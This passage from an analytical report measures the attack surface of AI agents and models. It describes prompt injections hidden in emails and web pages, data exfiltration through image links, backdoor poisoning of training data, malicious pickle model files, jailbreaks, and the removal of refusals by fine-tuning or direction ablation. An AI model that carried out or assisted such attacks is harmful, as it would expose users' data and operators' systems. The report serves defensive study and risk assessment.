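The software shows the agent a risky tool only if the tool lies on the best route to the user's goal and a trusted step has authorized its use. For example, if the user asks for a reply to a colleague's email, the agent can search, read and draft, but the sending tool stays hidden until the software has confirmed the recipient. The software multiplies each route's risk weights by a penalty that the operator sets, adds the number of steps, and chooses the route with the lowest total. At the default penalty of 2, a high-risk tool adds 8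 to the total, so the software still chooses a safe route that is up to seven steps longer.

Iyer and Babu tested five ways of choosing which tools the agent could see, on 182 simulated tasks with a registry of 100 tools. They ran the injections on 80 of those tasks, using a simulated agent that always obeyed an injection if it could see the required tool.

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Weighted score | Injections that succeeded |
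|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| All that could run at that step | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| Next one needed, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

All five completed every task. The keyword filter cut the weighted score by 92% but stopped no injections, and the last two rows have similar scores but different outcomes. The score is a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed because it is an average, which can be low even when the wrong tool is visible at one step.

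With seven commercially hosted models, as with the simulated agent, injections succeeded 25% of the time when the filter ignored risk and never under the gating method. The 25% matches the share of test tasks that Iyer and Babu built with a dangerous shortcut. The seven models probably scored the same because the filter had already narrowed the choice of tools and the test forced the models to call one wherever the service allowed it.

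The protection works only if attackers cannot forge authorization. When Iyer and Babu let injected text set the authorization, the attack success rate returned to 25%. Preventing forgery may be hard in practice. In their benchmark, the tool that reads an email also confirms the recipient, so the same tool handles the attacker's text and unlocks sending. They keep that text from affecting the confirmation by using verified metadata rather than the message body. The method also does not prevent the agent from using an authorized tool with the wrong arguments, or from combining individually harmless tools in dangerous ways. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk labels and injections themselves, and they name the lack of an independent test as the most important gap.

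### Following the easiest path

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) focuses on combinations. It starts from a harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. Its example is a developer who runs a booking website and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands on the developer's computer, query the customer database and answer support emails. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

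A malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment, hoping to obtain other customers' records. The theft requires a successful injection and an open exit. Van hamme and colleagues rate every route to each as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), according to the skill it demands and the controls in its way. An attacker will choose the easiest route, so they take the highest rating for injection and the highest for exits. Both parts have to work, so the lower of these two ratings becomes the likelihood:

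risk = impact × min(easiest injection, easiest exit)

The impact of losing customer data is high, and so is the likelihood of an injection, because the agent's job includes reading customers' emails. The exits decide the rest:

| Controls | Commands with network access | Email | Auto-loaded image links | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Open | Open | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Network sandbox | Blocked | Open | Open | 3 × 3 = 9 |
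| Sandbox, approved recipients and cleaned links | Blocked | Restricted | Restricted | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The sandbox blocks network access for commands the agent runs, but the email tool runs outside the sandbox. The agent can also put customer data in the address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server. The risk falls only when the developer also limits email to approved recipients and removes suspicious links from replies.

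The sandbox shrinks the attack surface by removing an exit, but it leaves the easiest path open. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both the easiest path and the full set of paths. The full set matters because several moderately difficult paths can add up to a serious risk, which their formula may underestimate.

Another attack on the same database works without sending any data out. An attacker puts an instruction in a web page that the agent reads for the developer, and the agent follows it and runs an enormous query that ties up the database and takes the booking site down. This risk is also 9, and the sandbox again doesn't reduce it, because the agent needs the database to do its work. Limiting the running time and cost of queries and the number of connections reduces the risk to 3.

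All these ratings are expert judgements about a modelled deployment, and Van hamme and colleagues did not measure any attacks. The scores can be used for ranking, but a score of 3 doesn't mean something is a third as dangerous as a 9.

### Analysis: how far the original metric carries over

Manadhata and Wing designed their metric for conventional programs such as mail servers. None of the 2026 studies above tests the metric directly, so the comparison with agents is this report's own analysis.

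Their theorem still holds in its basic form. If an agent gains a tool and nothing else changes, every potential attack on the old version remains possible and some new ones appear. But the theorem doesn't cover how likely attacks are. For example, a tool that asks the user to confirm a payment adds an entry point but may make the agent much safer.

Assuming that every entry point is exploitable is more reasonable for agents than it was for mail servers, because any text that reaches a model has some chance of redirecting it, while a well-written login function may have no flaw. Iyer and Babu make the same assumption when they simulate an obedient agent.

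Adding up resources works less well. If every item counts equally, an agent with three ways to send data out and no private data scores 3. An agent with one source of private data, one source of untrusted text and one way to send data out also scores 3, but only this second agent can leak anything private. Manadhata and Wing's three separate totals don't solve this, because they count entry points and exit points in the same total. MATRA's formula handles it correctly, because a missing element lowers the likelihood no matter how many of the others there are.

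Effort also means something different for agents. Manadhata and Wing derive it from the access rights an attacker must acquire. Anyone can send an email, so by that measure the effort would be 1 for every agent that reads a mailbox. Yet when Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same 949 attack cases against five models, with the same tools and without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. An operator can therefore change the effort by changing the model, even if the tools and permissions stay the same. A low success rate does not always mean that a model is robust. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded in only 2.1% of cases, but the model completed just 27.8% of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's 0.0% may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger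 ones might succeed.

The largest difference concerns indirect paths, which Manadhata's team left out of its main scores. Most paths in an agent are indirect. Text comes in through one tool, passes through the model and influences a call to another tool. Five sources of text and four tools that can do harm give 20 such paths, not counting longer ones. Dehghantanha describes attacks in which each step looks harmless by itself but the agent uses one tool to set up the next, for example by writing a file that another tool later reads.

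Dehghantanha's proposed measure, privilege-escalation distance, is the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action. If a README can mislead a coding assistant, the path runs from the file to the model to the command line, a distance of two. Requiring approval before each command would make it three. The measure captures indirect paths, but it counts every step equally, no matter how hard the step is to pass, so an approval that users grant without reading adds as much distance as one they check carefully.

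### Harm without an attacker

Van hamme and colleagues include a case with no attacker. The developer asks OpenClaw to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that bookings be unpaid, so it also cancels paid bookings. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system attempts refunds, and the revenue report is wrong.

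They score this risk at 6, from a moderate likelihood and a high impact. The impact rating is debatable, because they rate deliberate damage to the database as high but accidental damage as only moderate. The scenario uses the high rating, and the moderate one would give a score of 4. Giving the agent read-only access reduces the published score to 3, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the bookings it was supposed to cancel. They also suggest having the agent prepare the change and a person confirm it before the database makes it permanent, which would let the agent keep this function.

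The usual definition of attack surface excludes this accident because nobody used an entry point to cause it. But the same permission made both the accident and a deliberate attack possible, and the same restriction would limit both. This is the main reason to widen the concept to cover everything an AI system can do. Iyer and Babu's count partly does this, because it includes every risky tool the agent can see. They point out that a mistaken plan can trigger such a tool as easily as an injection can. A drawback of the wider concept is that two agents with identical tools get the same score, even if one reads strangers' email and the other reads only its owner's notes.

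## Attacks on the model, its supply chain and society

Prompt injection works on a finished model, but an attacker can also start earlier, because developers train models on text from strangers, share them as files and run them with other people's software. Some attackers want the model itself, which they can take by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make it up.

| Stage | What the attacker can reach | What the attack yields |
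|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on large amounts of text | Web pages that developers may collect | A hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Examples from contractors, or a fine-tuning service | A hidden behaviour, or a model that no longer refuses |
| Distribution | An account on a site that hosts model files | Control of any computer that loads the file |
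| Serving | A network connection to the software that runs the model | Control of the server |
| Use | Ordinary queries | Forbidden answers, training data or a partial copy of the model |
| Storage | The staff, buildings or computers of the company that holds the weights | The whole model |
| Open release | The published weights | A copy without safeguards |

Three public references classify these attacks. NIST's AI 100-2 report sorts them by stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. MITRE ATLAS sorts them by tactic, from reconnaissance to final impact. OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications ranks ten kinds of risk. A security team can use these references to check for kinds of attack it has overlooked, but they don't measure how exposed a particular system is.

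### Poisoning the training data

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Routine tests will probably miss it because the testers don't know the trigger. Much pretraining text comes from the public web, so an attacker can try to plant a backdoor by publishing pages that teach it.

Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The main experiment had four steps:

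1. The researchers made poisoned documents, each consisting of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.
2. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these through the training data.
3. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights).
4. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is.

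The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This backdoor is more dangerous than one that makes a model produce gibberish, but planting it requires access to the fine-tuning data, and getting that access is harder than publishing a web page.

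The study did not show that anyone can do this to a leading commercial model. Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. The researchers also did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safeguards or insert flaws into code.

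Souly and colleagues conclude that the attack surface grows with the training data while the attacker's task stays about the same size. The number of places where someone could plant a document does grow, but Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen pages into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. Developers who filter their data well can therefore make attacks harder even as the collection grows.

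### Model files that run code

Many developers download a trained model from a hub such as Hugging Face instead of training their own. Some of these models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and loading such a file can run an attacker's code:

1. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries them out in order as it loads the file.
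2. One kind of instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls that function with values stored in the file. An honest file uses them to rebuild the tables of numbers that hold the weights.
3. Python's standard loader doesn't restrict which functions a file can name. An attacker can choose one that runs operating system commands.
4. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, before the model has received any input. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

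The security company JFrog reported in February 2024 that it had found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider remote control of the victim's machine. Some may have been researchers' experiments. A year later, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Their creators had put the malicious instructions at the start of a deliberately broken file. The scanner could not process the file, but Python ran the instructions before it reached the broken part.

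A file in Hugging Face's safetensors format holds only tables of numbers and a description of them, so the loader has no instructions to run. Since early 2025, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has by default limited pickle files to an approved list of functions. These changes are attack surface reduction as Howard meant it, because users lose almost nothing they need.

Neither change helps if the weights themselves contain a backdoor. Some models also still come with separate Python code that the user must run. Plug-ins carry a similar risk. Dehghantanha gives the example of a malicious calculator plug-in that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges.

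### Attacks on a model in use

The software that serves models has ordinary programming flaws. In November 2025 Oligo Security reported that several serving programs, including vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, had loaded pickled objects received over a network connection, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws in 11 frameworks for building language model applications. Manadhata and Wing's metric suits this software well because the software's entry points are functions with known privileges and access rights.

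Jailbreaks require only ordinary user access. AISI reported in December 2025 that its testers had found a broadly effective jailbreak for every system they had examined. Finding one took experts about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later, so developers can make jailbreaks harder to find even if they can't yet prevent them.

A model's answers are also an exit point. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data. An attacker can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. According to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), the US government accused the developer of Kimi K3 of covertly distilling an Anthropic model.

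An attacker who steals a model's weights has an exact copy of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organization RAND, lists 38 attack vectors, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. The levels are a coarse measure of the attacker's effort, but they cover people and buildings, which Manadhata and Wing's measure, based on access rights, leaves out.

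### Removing a model's safeguards

A company that hosts a model can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These controls don't apply to someone who has stolen the weights or downloaded them from a developer that publishes them. The remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, which that person can change.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals by training it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This takes few examples because the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so a company that offers fine-tuning can make this attack possible without publishing any weights.

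Another method of removing refusals needs no examples of compliant answers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the numbers inside a model as it processed harmful and harmless requests, and used the average difference to find a pattern associated with refusal. When they removed that pattern from 13 open models, the models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities.

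Sometimes a model has few effective safeguards for an attacker to remove. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the model's weights. The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive cyber operations. According to TechInformed, the evaluators gave K3 initial access to a simulated company network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

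For its next model, Moonshot tried to limit what the model could do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes how the company removed cyber-related material from the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

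| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score and kept it below that of a rival anyone could already use, so in that limited sense Moonshot met its aim. But the released model still achieved more than four fifths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3, presumably because finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general coding skill.

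Filtering dangerous material out of training data may protect a model for longer than teaching it to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of pretraining, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as K3 with additional training, so Moonshot's filter probably came too late to affect what K3 had already learned. Moonshot also cannot recall the weights if an outsider restores the missing skills.

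### Society as the system under attack

In its widest sense, "attack surface" refers to the parts of a whole society that people using AI could attack, including hospitals, banks, elections and the software they share. AI adds to the danger mainly by reducing the effort an attack takes.

Open-weight models matter here because their developers can't supervise how people use them. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This gap gives defenders some time to prepare after a new ability appears in a closed model.

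AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, based on the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On narrow tasks, that model performed about as well as a closed model from February, and on longer simulated attacks, about as well as one from the previous November. An earlier AISI measurement had found a gap of six to ten months. The gap in general ability may be smaller. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

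One proposal for using this time is defensive acceleration, which the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. This differs from Howard's original idea. Microsoft could turn off services that most customers never used, but a country can't turn off its hospitals or payment systems. Defenders have to keep most of what society exposes running and make it harder to attack.

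Much of this work concerns open-source software. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 projects that underpin much of the internet. The model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587.

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Even a patch can help attackers, because open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, each costing roughly $1,000 and requiring only one click from the victim.

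A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone finds one. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude wrote machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. A proof instead covers every input up to a stated limit.

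EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, within certain limits, no input can cause a crash or a memory error. The proofs cover 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor running Linux. An attacker could still use a different entry point or log in with a stolen password.

This kind of hardening makes a library much safer but doesn't change its score on Manadhata and Wing's metric, because the metric doesn't account for bugs.

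People disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The patch figures support Papadatos's point about speed. Delangue's argument is stronger for shared software, where one repair can protect every user who installs it.

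A more basic objection is that broadening the term this far removes the features that made an attack surface measurable. Manadhata and Wing could compare two mail servers because each had a boundary, a finite list of entry points and known access rights. A society has no agreed boundary, and nobody can list every way to deceive its citizens or disrupt its hospitals. Researchers can still measure parts of the problem, such as the number of unpatched flaws or how many months open models trail closed ones. But they have no common unit for adding these figures. Howard, Pincus and Wing already had this problem with the sockets and accounts on a single computer.
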